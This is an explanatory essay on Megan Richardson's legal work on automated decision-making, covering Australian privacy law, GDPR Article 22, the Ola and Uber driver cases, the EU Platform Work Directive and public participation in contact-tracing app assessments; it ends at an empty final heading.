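# Megan Richardson on the legal governance of automated decision-making

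## Richardson's role at ADM+S and the Australian law they began from

Megan Richardson is a legal scholar at the University of Melbourne who works on privacy, intellectual property and law reform. Since 2020, much of Richardson's writing, most of it with co-authors, has concerned automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make all or a substantial part of a decision about a person. Richardson examines what rights people should have when software helps make decisions about them, and how far privacy law can supply those rights.

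Suppose someone applies to rent a flat through an online platform and uploads payslips, references and a rental history. Software scores and ranks all the applicants, and the letting agent telephones the first five. A person picks the tenant, but the software has in effect rejected everyone ranked sixth or lower, and those applicants may never learn that they were scored.

Richardson had long been involved in privacy law reform before turning to such problems. Melbourne Law School records that the Australian Law Reform Commission, which advises the federal government, convened Richardson and other scholars to work out what "privacy" meant for its 2006 to 2008 inquiry. Richardson also sat on the advisory committee for the Commission's later inquiry into serious invasions of privacy. The inquiry's 2014 report set out a design for a right to sue, and parliament enacted a version of it in 2024.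 Richardson held a chair at the Law School until February 2024, and the University of Melbourne's *Prof Megan Richardson* page now lists Richardson as a Professorial Fellow, an honorary post.

### The Centre and the chief investigator role

The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) is a research centre spanning nine Australian universities, with headquarters at RMIT University in Melbourne. It is funded in part by the Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal body. The Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Cooperation with the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* puts its total funding at 71.1 million Australian dollars, of which the government pledged 31.8 million in October 2019 and partner institutions the rest.

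ADM+S divides its research into four programs (data, machines, institutions and people) and applies them to news and media, transport, social services and health. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, the Centre and the New South Wales Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the state's public bodies, searched for automated systems in New South Wales state and local government and found more than 270.

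Chief investigators lead the research programs and focus areas, as ADM+S's *Chief Investigators* page explains. Richardson was one of them, though for only part of the Centre's life. The Centre began operating on 28 August 2020, and the University of Melbourne lists its 2020 grant among Richardson's highlights. By the annual report for 2023, ADM+S counted Richardson among its 68 affiliates and no longer among its 20 chief investigators. The role therefore falls somewhere between those two points, and an undated profile in the university's magazine, Pursuit's *Professor Megan Richardson*, which still gives the title, is out of date. (The Richardson among today's chief investigators is Michael Richardson of UNSW Sydney.)

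Richardson published two main books in these years. *Advanced Introduction to Privacy Law* came out in 2020, and a history, *The Right to Privacy 1914–1948*, followed in 2023. The main shorter works are an essay on privacy and the Australian Constitution (2021), a chapter on artificial intelligence and sensitive inferences (2022), the chapter "Trust, Confidence and Data Rights" (2023), and two 2023 articles on a "right of social dialogue", one about automated decisions in general and the other about contact-tracing technologies. Richardson also continued to publish on intellectual property.

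Matching dates and subjects are not enough to credit all of this work to the Centre. The general article on social dialogue has a documented tie, but it lists Centre funding for two of Richardson's co-authors and not for Richardson. The Centre's 2023 membership list includes all three co-authors: Jake Goldenfein as a chief investigator, Aitor Jiménez as a research fellow and Damian Clifford as an affiliate.

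### How the Privacy Act works

Australia's main federal law on personal information is the Privacy Act 1988. Parliament passed it to govern federal agencies and extended it to private business from December 2001. It is what Europeans call a data protection law, one that regulates how organisations collect, use and disclose information about identifiable people.

The whole Act depends on the term "personal information", which means information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable person, whether true or not and whether recorded or not. A renter's payslip clearly qualifies. The ranking score very probably does too, because it amounts to an opinion about a named applicant.

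Thirteen Australian Privacy Principles set out what an organisation must do with such information, roughly in the order the organisation handles it. The rental platform may collect only what it reasonably needs for its functions, and must take reasonable steps to tell applicants why it wants the information and who it usually passes it to. If it collects a payslip to assess a tenancy, it generally may not use the payslip for an unrelated purpose without consent. It must take reasonable steps to keep the information accurate and secure, and to destroy or de-identify it once the platform no longer needs it. Applicants can ask to see what the platform holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. Stricter rules apply to "sensitive information", such as health or political opinion.

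People have a right to see their information, but a private organisation may refuse access where it would reveal evaluative information that the organisation generated in a commercially sensitive decision-making process. A platform could try to rely on this exception to give applicants their payslips but withhold their scores. The principles also do not require it to tell an unsuccessful applicant why the application failed, to have a person review it, or to give renters any say in how the ranking works. The Act has no counterpart to Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which deals with significant decisions based solely on automated processing. However, amendments passed in 2024 require organisations to disclose some uses of automated decisions in their privacy policies.

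A regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, handles most enforcement. A person normally complains first to the organisation and then to the Office, which can investigate and try to broker a settlement. If that fails, the Commissioner can make a formal determination, which may include compensation, and a court can enforce it. For serious breaches, the Commissioner can ask a court for civil penalties. People ordinarily cannot go straight to court for damages because an organisation broke one of the principles. A complaints system suits people who know that something has gone wrong, so a renter who has never heard of the score is badly placed to use it.

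Then there are the exemptions, which are unusually broad for a law of this type:

- **Small business.** Most businesses with an annual turnover of 3 million Australian dollars or less fall outside the Act, with exceptions for health services and for some businesses that trade in personal information, among others. The letting agency in the example may well be exempt even if the platform is not.
- **Employee records.** A private employer is exempt when it handles a record about a current or former employee in a way that relates directly to the employment. The exemption has limits. In 2019 the appeal bench of Australia's workplace tribunal ruled for a sawmill worker, Jeremy Lee, whose employer had dismissed him for refusing to use a fingerprint scanner. The bench held that the exemption covers records an employer already holds and does not reach the collection of new ones. Even so, it removes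 much of what an employer's software does with data about staff.
- **Politics and journalism.** Registered political parties are exempt, and so are media organisations acting in the course of journalism if they have publicly committed themselves to privacy standards.

The federal Act also does not cover state and local governments, which it leaves to the states to regulate. The 270 or so systems that ADM+S helped to find in New South Wales come under that state's own privacy statute.

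### A constitution with no right to privacy

Where there is a constitutional right to privacy, courts have some means of testing gaps like these. *The Right to Privacy and the Australian Constitution* (Richardson, 2021) begins from the fact that Australia has no such right. The essay started as a talk at the end of 2020, and Richardson remarks on the irony of discussing privacy as a constitutional issue in Australia when that year had made the lack of such a right so clear. Richardson considers the right absent whether privacy has its traditional meaning of "freedom from intrusion into private life" or the more extended meaning of control over personal information.

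A High Court case from the same year illustrates the position. Federal police had searched the home of the journalist Annika Smethurst and copied data from a mobile phone. In April 2020 all seven judges held the search warrant invalid, but a majority of four declined to order the police to give up or destroy the data.

Statutes partly fill this gap. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have human rights Acts that mention privacy, and the federal parliament passed the Privacy Act partly to meet Australia's obligations under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But a parliament can narrow the protections it has enacted, and parliament itself created the exemptions above.

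Richardson contrasts this absence with the implied freedom of political communication, which the High Court considers inherent in the Constitution's democratic principles. The Court recognised the freedom in 1992, when it struck down a federal ban on political advertising on radio and television during elections. It reasoned that the Constitution requires the people to choose their members of parliament, and that they cannot make a genuine choice unless they can communicate about politics, so parliament may not burden that communication without adequate justification. The freedom limits the power to make laws, but does not give anyone a personal right of the kind Americans have under the First Amendment.

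As a result, someone who thinks a privacy statute restricts political speech too heavily can ask a court to strike it down, but someone who thinks it protects privacy too little has no equivalent constitutional argument. Concern for political speech can also limit privacy protection through politics. When the government introduced the exemption for political parties in 2000, it defended the exemption as a way of encouraging freedom of political communication.

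The High Court has not recognised a constitutional right to privacy, but it could arguably imply one, as it did the freedom of political communication. People who suspect that someone is recording what they read, whom they meet and what they say about politics will probably do less of all three, which makes elections less free. However, the Court confines such implications to what the text and structure of the Constitution require, so an implied privacy right would reach only about as far as voters need it to in order to choose their representatives. It might cover covert surveillance of a political meeting but would be hard to extend to a tenancy application. It would also restrain governments and not private companies, so for most commercial uses of ADM, any new protection has to come from legislation.

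### Privacy, data protection and data rights

The two meanings of privacy in the 2021 essay affect what such legislation should look like. Richardson treats "data protection" as another name for the extended sense of privacy, control over personal information. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, by contrast, treats respect for private life and the protection of personal data as separate rights, in consecutive articles. On Richardson's usage the two are more closely related, and a person can have a privacy interest in a tenancy score even though nobody has looked into their home or read their letters.

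Law of this sort predates computers. The University of Melbourne lists another 2023 publication by Richardson, a chapter on *Pollard v Photographic Company*, an English case from 1888. A photographer had taken a woman's portrait for a fee, then used it on a Christmas card that he displayed for sale in his shop. The judge stopped him because he had breached an implied term of their contract and her confidence. She had willingly given him her likeness, and he wronged her by using it for something else. The Privacy Act's rule against unrelated uses of personal information rests on much the same idea.

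Richardson's history, *The Right to Privacy 1914–1948*, ends in the year the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose twelfth article prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection statute in 1970. Richardson's *Advanced Introduction to Privacy Law* appeared in 2020, two years after the GDPR took effect. Richardson's work on automated decisions is thus part of a much longer study of privacy.

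A further step is data rights, which are legal rights that people hold over the use of data about them, such as rights of access, explanation and challenge. Most of the Australian Privacy Principles instead put duties on organisations, which apply whether or not anyone asks. The main exceptions are access and correction, which deal with the information that goes into a decision. A renter can use them to fix a wrong figure on a payslip record, but they are of little help if the figures are all correct and the renter objects to the way the platform ranks people.

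## A right to take part in automated decisions

A renter who objects to how a platform ranks people needs some right to question the ranking itself. Article 22 of the GDPR already provides roughly that right in European law. In *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), Damian Clifford, Jake Goldenfein, Aitor Jiménez and Richardson argue that Article 22 gives people a part in decisions about them, as well as restricting what organisations may leave to software. They think this right, which gig workers are now testing in court, could be extended to everyone.

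"Social dialogue" is the European Union's usual term for talks between employers and workers' representatives. The four authors take the phrase from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for a Platform Work Directive, which aimed to promote "social dialogue on algorithmic management", meaning the use of software to allocate, monitor, reward and discipline work. Their right of social dialogue extends the idea beyond employees to anyone seriously affected by an automated decision, who should be able to expect information, a hearing and some involvement. Richardson has also applied the idea to impact assessments.

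### Article 22 and a suspended driver

Article 22 lets people refuse decisions that software makes entirely on its own, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

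Clifford and colleagues put most weight on these minimum safeguards. They do not think Article 22 aims to stop automated decisions altogether, since its exceptions allow many of them. But no contract can remove the safeguards. Even if a platform's terms of service provide for automatic suspension and a driver accepts them, the driver can still insist on reaching a person and arguing the case.

Suppose a ride-hailing platform's software blocks a driver's account because several trips ran much longer than predicted, which it treats as a sign of fraud. The driver was actually avoiding roadworks. Nobody at the platform looked at the case, so the software alone made the decision. The decision has a significant effect because the driver cannot earn anything through the app until the block is lifted.

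The platform will probably reply that it needs automatic blocks to perform its contracts with drivers. If a court disagrees, and neither consent nor a statute covers the block, the suspension is unlawful. If the court agrees, the platform may use automatic blocks, but it must give the driver access to an employee who can lift the block, and let the driver explain the roadworks and dispute the finding of fraud. Article 15 of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Without that information, the driver might never learn that trip length was the problem, and so would not know what to contest.

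### From works councils to data protection

The paper supports its democratic reading of Article 22 with a history of workers' rights. In the early twentieth century, as employers reorganised factories around machines and measured efficiency, many European workers asked for a say in the changes. Germany's 1919 constitution provided for works councils, which represent a firm's staff, and a 1920 statute gave them a part in regulating working conditions and in hiring and dismissal. Germany brought the councils back after the Second World War, and several western European countries followed.

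In 1989 the European Community's non-binding charter of workers' social rights called for "information, consultation and participation" of workers, including when a firm introduces technology with major implications for them. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has bound member states since 2009, but its Article 27 guarantees workers information and consultation and does not mention participation.

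Article 27 does little for most gig workers, who take jobs one at a time through an app, because platforms generally deny that these workers are employees. Article 8 of the same Charter, on the protection of personal data, covers everyone who works, whatever their contract, and Article 22 of the GDPR gives effect to it. Gig workers can therefore use Article 22 without first proving that they are employees, which is the main practical advantage of data protection law for them.

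The right also has precedents in data protection law. A French statute of 1978 prohibited decisions that judged human conduct solely on the basis of an automatic profile, and entitled people to know and dispute the logic an organisation used against them. The 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR allowed automated decisions under a contract if there were suitable safeguards, such as a chance for people to put their point of view. The GDPR added human intervention and a right to contest the decision.

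Clifford and colleagues describe the two histories together as the "intellectual milieu" of Article 22. The link between the data protection statutes is fairly direct. The link to works councils is looser, and they offer it as an interpretation, without evidence that any drafter of Article 22 had works councils in mind. A works council also represents a whole workforce and can often intervene before a firm changes anything, while Article 22 gives one person a hearing about one decision.

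To address that difference, the authors look to other parts of the GDPR. Article 80 lets a non-profit body bring complaints and court claims on people's behalf, and Article 88 lets national laws and collective agreements set more specific rules for employees' data. The authors think unions and similar groups could combine these provisions with Article 22 to gain some influence over the software that manages work. Several groups of drivers have since tried at least the litigation part of this approach.

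### "Solely" automated: the Ola and Uber cases

Suspended drivers could be in a different position if the software only proposed blocking their accounts and an employee who handles dozens of such proposals an hour clicked "approve". On a literal reading of Article 22, the decision would no longer be "solely" automated, and the driver would lose all of its protections.

The legal scholars Paul de Hert and Guillermo Lazcoz made this objection in 2021. They proposed rewriting Article 22 to cover any automated decision "without meaningful human intervention", and to give people the safeguards whichever exception the organisation relies on. Clifford and colleagues agree that this would be clearer, but think Article 22 already achieves the same result if courts do not read "solely" too literally. European data protection authorities take a similar view in their guidance, which Adams-Prassl reproduces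 in *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025). Under this guidance, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

The authors had mixed evidence about whether courts would agree. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in three cases that drivers, mostly from the United Kingdom, had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. A drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that collects data about platforms to support collective bargaining, backed the claims. The court examined the companies' systems one by one:

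| System | What it did | Ruling in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ola penalties and deductions | Charged drivers for rides it classed as invalid | Inside Article 22: the charge affected drivers' rights under their contract |
| Ola fraud assessments | Looked for signs of fraud, which could lead to suspension | Outside: no significant effect, or some human evaluation |
| Ola earnings profile | Profiled drivers' earnings, with consequences for bonuses | Outside: no significant effect shown |
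| Ola "Guardian" | Detected irregular trips and prompted calls to check on passengers | Outside: no significant effect shown |
| Ola ride allocation | Assigned trips to drivers | Outside: no significant effect shown |
| Uber matching | Paired passengers with drivers | Outside: no significant effect shown |
| Uber deactivation | Flagged possible fraud for a team that could close accounts | Outside: people made the final decision |

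The court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria for its penalty decisions and the role they played, so that drivers could check whether the decisions were correct and lawful. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, believed this was the first time a European court had recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR. Oddly, the court treated a system that docked money for a single ride as significant, but not the systems that decided how much work a driver received.

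The deactivation ruling matters most for the meaning of "solely". According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber told the court that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that two of its members had to agree before closing an account. The drivers did not dispute this, and Dutch civil procedure treats an undisputed statement as proven. The ruling is therefore weak authority for the view that any human step takes a decision outside Article 22.

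On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed these outcomes. It found little evidence of what Uber's reviewers had actually done. Their part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a phrase quoted by Fountain Court, the barristers' chambers of Jacob Turner, who had advised the drivers' lawyer. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court held three of the four deactivated drivers had been subject to solely automated decisions. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account.

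The court also took a broader view of which effects are significant. Lomas (2023) reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* that ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores all met the test. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

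Clifford and colleagues had a stronger case than they presented. Their June 2023 article still treated the 2021 rulings as the leading decisions, but the appeal court had since reached the result they wanted on token review without any change to the text.

In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) points out that the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. If an employee relies heavily on a score to reject someone, that person may therefore have no right to learn how the score works. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 ordered disclosure about a decision that was not fully automated. De Hert and Lazcoz's rewriting would not clearly help here either, since an employee who takes the score seriously is still intervening meaningfully.

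Where the right applies, the Amsterdam court held that companies must disclose the factors they took into account and their relative weight at an aggregated level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber and Ola argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court allowed them to withhold some details but not to refuse an explanation altogether.

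The EU's Court of Justice has since widened Article 22 in another way. In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, a German credit agency had calculated a score and a lender had made the final decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could help a renter in Europe if the letting agent calls only the applicants that software ranks highest. In February 2025, the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

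Regulators have also begun to enforce Article 22 on behalf of groups. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros on Uber for automatically suspending drivers it suspected of fraud, and for suspending or permanently removing drivers over low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. A French human rights association started the case with a collective complaint for more than 170 drivers, which is close to the use of Article 80 that the four authors had hoped for. But the fine came about six years after the association complained in 2020 about practices that ran from 2018 to 2022. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed the fine.

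### The Platform Work Directive

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have given workers something closer to ordinary social dialogue. Platforms would have had to explain how their systems work, monitor the effects on working conditions with enough staff, give reasons for significant decisions, and have a person review those decisions on request. They would also have had to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing a system. A platform with more than 500 workers in a country would have had to pay for an expert to assist the representatives.

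Clifford and colleagues describe the proposal as an extension of Article 22, which turns a general right into detailed rules for one kind of work. It also repaired a weakness, because it covered decisions that software merely supports. They take this as evidence that legislators can carry the core of Article 22 into new fields, perhaps outside Europe as well. (Australia's 2024 rule on automated decisions only requires disclosure.)

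They concede that the proposal had several limits. It gave little insight into how platforms direct and evaluate work from day to day. It did not deal with what the legal scholar Vena Dubal calls "algorithmic wage discrimination", where software varies pay from one worker or job to another. Consultation might also calm conflict between platforms and workers without giving workers any real influence. And the right to social dialogue was the only one of the proposal's protections against automated systems reserved for employees, although many people affected by algorithmic management are self-employed.

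The authors suggest that Article 22 could fill that last gap, but it can do so only in part. A self-employed driver can use it to contest a suspension, and a union can help, but it does not oblige the platform to consult anybody before installing the software. On pay, by contrast, the authors may have been too cautious about the GDPR. A month before they finalised the article, the Amsterdam appeal court treated automated price calculation as a decision that Uber must explain.

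The EU adopted the Directive in October 2024. The final text is stricter on suspensions than the proposal, because a human must now take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. In the roadworks example, the software could still flag the trips, but a person would have to decide on the block before it took effect. Courts will still have to settle how much attention that person must give the decision, and the Amsterdam appeal rulings offer a test. The final text's rules on transparency and review cover earnings and the pricing of individual jobs, but they do not forbid using algorithms to vary pay.

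Consultation remains a right of employees' representatives. But the Directive also presumes that platform workers are employees, though the platform can rebut this, as the employment lawyers Parekh and Bell note in *EU Platform Work Directive*. The presumption should bring more drivers within the right to consultation.

Most countries have not yet put any of this into effect. On the eve of the 2 December 2026 deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws, and that about half of the other 24 member states were debating them. A day after the deadline, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, put the number at four. The fourth is probably Lithuania, which appears with the other three in the keywords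 of Haász's (2026) article, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. A Czech draft law was due to take effect in January 2027, according to Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*.

A worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it, but the GDPR applies directly. For most of the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps, Article 22 of the GDPR is therefore still more useful than the directive.

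### One general right or many specific rules

Even if it is well enforced, Article 22 may not suit workers well. In *Opening the Black-Box in Private-Law Employment Relationships*, Gálvez Duran argues that an individual right is a poor way for workers to contest decisions by someone they depend on for a living. A driver who wants more work next week has good reason not to start a dispute with the platform. Gálvez Duran instead proposes "algorithmic co-governance", in which outsiders, ideally the workers' legal representatives, could negotiate, correct and overturn employers' tools. Spain has taken a step in that direction by requiring employers to tell works councils about the parameters and rules behind algorithmic decisions.

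The four authors would agree with much of this, since they want collective use of Article 22 and welcome consultation. But the collective provisions they find in the GDPR mainly offer help with complaints and lawsuits, and allow states and unions to agree on something better. A right to overturn a system needs new legislation, and Gálvez Duran's objection seems correct on this point.

Adams-Prassl, a labour lawyer at Oxford, doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. Human review can make decisions worse, for example when the reviewer has less information than the system uses or simply defers to it. A single rule for credit, health care, public services and employment will also be too vague for some and too detailed for others. Adams-Prassl would replace the broad ban with targeted ones, for example on automated dismissal, and with other safeguards suited to each setting.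 People could help shape a system before an organisation uses it, challenge individual decisions afterwards, or review its overall effects.

Most of that is compatible with social dialogue. Clifford and colleagues care more about the safeguards than about the ban, and Adams-Prassl's first safeguard is close to what they mean by involvement. They disagree with Adams-Prassl about whether one right can serve everyone. They observe that EU legislators have addressed automated decisions in one law after another, including a 2019 duty on traders to tell consumers when software has personalised a price, and they speculate that a general, free-standing right is emerging. The same laws fit Adams-Prassl's view at least as well, because legislators wrote a different rule each time. The 2019 duty informs consumers but gives them no say in the price.

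The general right may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to recast the ban in Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate significant decisions. An organisation could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. The suspended driver would find it harder to argue that automatic blocks are unlawful in themselves, but would keep the rights to reach a person, state a view and contest the block.

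## Public participation in impact assessments, and when to trust a technology

Article 22 gives people a hearing after software has made a decision about them. By then an organisation has chosen the software and decided what data to use. An impact assessment, a documented study of a technology's likely effects on people's rights, can be done earlier, while the design can still change. Bosua, Clifford and Richardson (2023), in *Contact-Tracing Technologies and the Problem of Trust*, propose a right of social dialogue at this stage too, an idea that originated in European labour relations.

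The EU's GDPR requires organisations to assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. They must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives "where appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion. In Australia, a binding code has required federal agencies to assess high-risk projects since 2018, but it does not require them to consult the public. Australian private companies have no general duty to carry out an assessment.

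### Two contact-tracing apps

Bosua and colleagues compare two COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, Australia's COVIDSafe and the Dutch CoronaMelder. Both used Bluetooth, a phone's short-range radio, to record which other phones had been nearby long enough for the virus to spread between their users. If one user tested positive, the others could get a warning. The apps differed mainly in where the record of contacts went.

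Users of COVIDSafe, Australia's contact tracing app, registered with a name, phone number, postcode and age range. According to Sibenco's *Australia vs NZ COVID contact tracing apps*, the phone stored encrypted details of each contact, including the date, duration and distance, and deleted them after 21 days. Users who tested positive could choose to upload these details to the government's central database, the National COVIDSafe Data Store. Health officials then telephoned the contacts.

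CoronaMelder ran on a system that Apple and Google had built. Phones exchanged random codes that changed every few minutes. Once the health service had confirmed a positive test, the infected user could publish the codes their phone had sent, and every other phone downloaded the list and checked it for matches. No central database recorded who had met whom. The Dutch app was the more automated of the two, since it warned people without an official deciding to.

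The Australian government hired a law firm, Maddocks, to assess the privacy risks of its COVIDSafe app, and wanted the result in much less than the usual minimum of six weeks, according to ADVOC's *Maddocks advises the Australian Government on privacy aspects of the COVIDSafe app*. That left little time to consult the public. The government published the assessment and its own response when it launched the app on 26 April 2020. In May, parliament added a new part to the Privacy Act that made it a crime to use the app's data for unrelated purposes or to force anyone to use the app.

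Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, later checked whether the app matched what the assessment had recommended. It did the checks between November 2020 and January 2021 but did not publish its report, *COVIDSafe Assessment 3* (2021), until October 2021, eighteen months after the app's launch.

The Dutch government took longer and consulted more people. In April 2020 it held a public online weekend to test seven proposed apps, found none good enough, and started again with its own open-source design. It commissioned a data protection assessment, a study of security threats and an ethical analysis. *The Dutch COVID-19 Contact Tracing App (the CoronaMelder)* describes how researchers then tested the new app with people who differed in digital literacy, education and ethnicity, to help the health ministry decide whether to launch it.

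Many official bodies also advised on CoronaMelder. In *Considerations arising from the letter to parliament on the introduction of 'CoronaMelder'* (2020), the Rathenau Instituut, which advises the Dutch parliament on technology, mentions advice from the Council of State, the data protection authority and a ministry committee, as well as a second opinion on the privacy assessment. Some of this advice shaped the law. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and others feared that third parties would make the app compulsory, so the statute that authorised it prohibited anyone from requiring its use. The app launched in October 2020.

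Bosua and colleagues conclude that the Dutch effort "paid off". In their view CoronaMelder was better designed, took more account of human rights, and won more trust than COVIDSafe. But they call these benefits "marginal" compared with manual contact tracing, especially in communities that were already marginalised.

COVIDSafe's results were poor. *The impact of mobile contact tracing technologies in Australia and Aotearoa-New Zealand* (Ramachandran, 2021) reports that it had more than 6 million users within four months. Registrations eventually reached about 7.9 million, but when the government shut the app down in August 2022, it said the app had found only two infected people whom manual tracers had missed. CoronaMelder's usefulness is harder to measure, because its design prevented the health service from seeing who had received a warning. *The Dutch COVID-19 Notification App* cites an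 estimate that such an app needs more than half the population to use it at the same time, and neither app came close to that level.

### Who takes part, when, and with what effect

The Dutch consultation was mostly with institutions and experts. Members of the public tested whether the app was clear and easy to use, a smaller role than helping to decide what it should do. Bosua and colleagues want to go further and give the people whose data rights are at stake a right "to participate fully in the impact assessment process".

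Turning that into a procedure means first deciding who these people are. They include app users, but also the people whose information was in the contact records that Australian users uploaded. People who never installed an app could also be affected, for example if a café turned them away. At a 2020 roundtable that Richardson co-hosted, Julian Thomas of RMIT urged closer attention to what using or not using such apps would mean for disadvantaged groups. A government that consulted only willing users would miss many of those affected. A whole population cannot take part in an assessment, so some participants would have to be representatives, such as patient groups or migrant organisations.

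The timing of participation matters at least as much. The most important choice for privacy was whether to keep a central database, and anyone who joined after that choice could improve little beyond the wording on the screens. The Dutch public weekend in April came early enough to affect the basic design. Participation is also useful after launch, when people know how the technology works in practice. GGD GHOR Nederland, the Dutch health services' association, made a separate assessment for the evaluation of CoronaMelder, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) evaluatie CoronaMelder*, and the Australian regulator's check of COVIDSafe was another such opportunity.

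Participants could have anything from a right to comment to a veto. A middle course would be to require the government to answer each objection publicly and give reasons, much as the Australian government did with its lawyers' recommendations. This would suit a pandemic better than a veto, which could let a small group block a measure that protects everyone. It would still give people more influence than a survey does. For *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020), for example, Jonker, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues asked a representative sample of 900 Dutch people to choose between versions of an app. A government can learn from this which features people prefer, but the respondents cannot propose their own version or ask why the government wants an app at all.

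The Dutch process shows what more public participation might have added. In August 2020 the Rathenau Instituut was still asking how the government would manage its dependence on Google and Apple, how it would prevent stigma, and how people could complain or get redress. Someone who stood to lose a week's wages because of a mistaken warning might well have raised the question of complaints and redress sooner than a security expert.

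### Did consultation produce a better and more trusted app?

Bosua and colleagues make two arguments for participation. The first is that it leads to better decisions and more public trust, which they "hope (and expect)" will happen. The comparison of the two apps only modestly supports this argument, because the countries differed in so many other ways.

The claimed advantage of CoronaMelder's design over COVIDSafe's was partly due to timing. Apple and Google released their system in May 2020, about a month after COVIDSafe's launch. It kept contact records off central servers and worked more reliably on iPhones, where Apple's limits on background Bluetooth had often stopped COVIDSafe from recording contacts. The Dutch could therefore choose a design that Australia did not have when it launched its app. But this was not just luck, since the Dutch were still working on their app in May partly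 because they had publicly rejected the first seven. Australia could also have switched later, but never did.

Trust is even harder to compare. CoronaMelder's downloads (more than 5 million) and COVIDSafe's registrations each equalled roughly 30 per cent of the national population, which was about 17.5 million in the Netherlands and 26 million in Australia. These figures do not show how many people kept the app running or directly measure trust. Australians also faced strong pressure to sign up, because their government linked downloads to the easing of restrictions. According to *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App*, the Dutch ministry soon stopped promoting its app and left out extra features that might have attracted users. The Netherlands also had far more infections, which gave people there a better reason to install an app, so its similar uptake with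 less promotion might not reflect greater trust.

Australian evidence suggests that low infection rates are part of the explanation. Degeling (2022) reports on six online workshops in New South Wales where members of the public discussed the COVIDSafe app. A majority in every group found its protections appropriate, provided the app stayed voluntary, did not track location, and shared data only with local contact tracers. Informed citizens were willing to trade some privacy for control of the virus, but with so few cases, some would not trust the app until they saw benefits that justified its drawbacks. More consultation on privacy could not have provided those benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *It's complicated* similarly concludes from public discussions of pandemic technologies that people must first trust that the technology works.

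Richardson had earlier endorsed a different explanation in *Pulling Together or Pulling Apart* (Taylor, Richardson and Steele, 2021), which argues that people lose trust when privacy law, ethics and social norms diverge. The paper draws on Burdon and Wang's *Implementing COVIDSafe* (2021), which found such a mismatch in Australia: the law on COVIDSafe dealt with matters such as security and limits on use, while the government's campaign called downloading the app "the right thing to do" and refusal "un-Australian". The campaign appealed to people's duties to each other without a legal promise of fair treatment in return.

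This explanation is compatible with the later one, because early consultation might have exposed the mismatch. But it also suggests that a government could consult widely and still lose trust through a bad campaign. A fairer test would compare similar apps that launched at about the same time but involved different amounts of public consultation. Without such a comparison, the Dutch case shows only that a government can consult widely and still launch a working app in a pandemic, which is useful but not enough to support the first argument.

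### Rights that do not depend on trust

The second argument, described as "more basic", does not rely on any of this evidence. It holds that rights rest on dignity and liberty, and that governments should respect them "indeed especially" in a pandemic. Australia's parliament had a more practical aim. Gates explains in *The Commonwealth's Use of the Nationhood Power to Facilitate COVIDSafe* that it added the COVIDSafe rules to the Privacy Act to increase trust and therefore uptake. On that reasoning, the rules would lose much of their purpose if people were happy to download the app without them.

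The second argument is stronger but incomplete, because a government could respect privacy by relying on a careful assessment written by experts alone. The case for public participation also needs the premise that people are entitled to a say in systems that seriously affect them, even if the experts would have reached the same result. The renter who cannot get a flat without being scored has a strong claim to such a say. The claim is weaker for an app that people are free to ignore, although the uploads about other people and the pressure to sign up both strengthen it.

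Participation also takes time, and CoronaMelder arrived more than five months after COVIDSafe. If an app saves lives, people could die during a delay that long, and they have rights too. Since both apps added little to manual tracing, the delay probably did the Dutch little harm. Online workshops like the ones in New South Wales could make a future consultation much quicker.

### Digital assistants that people trust too much

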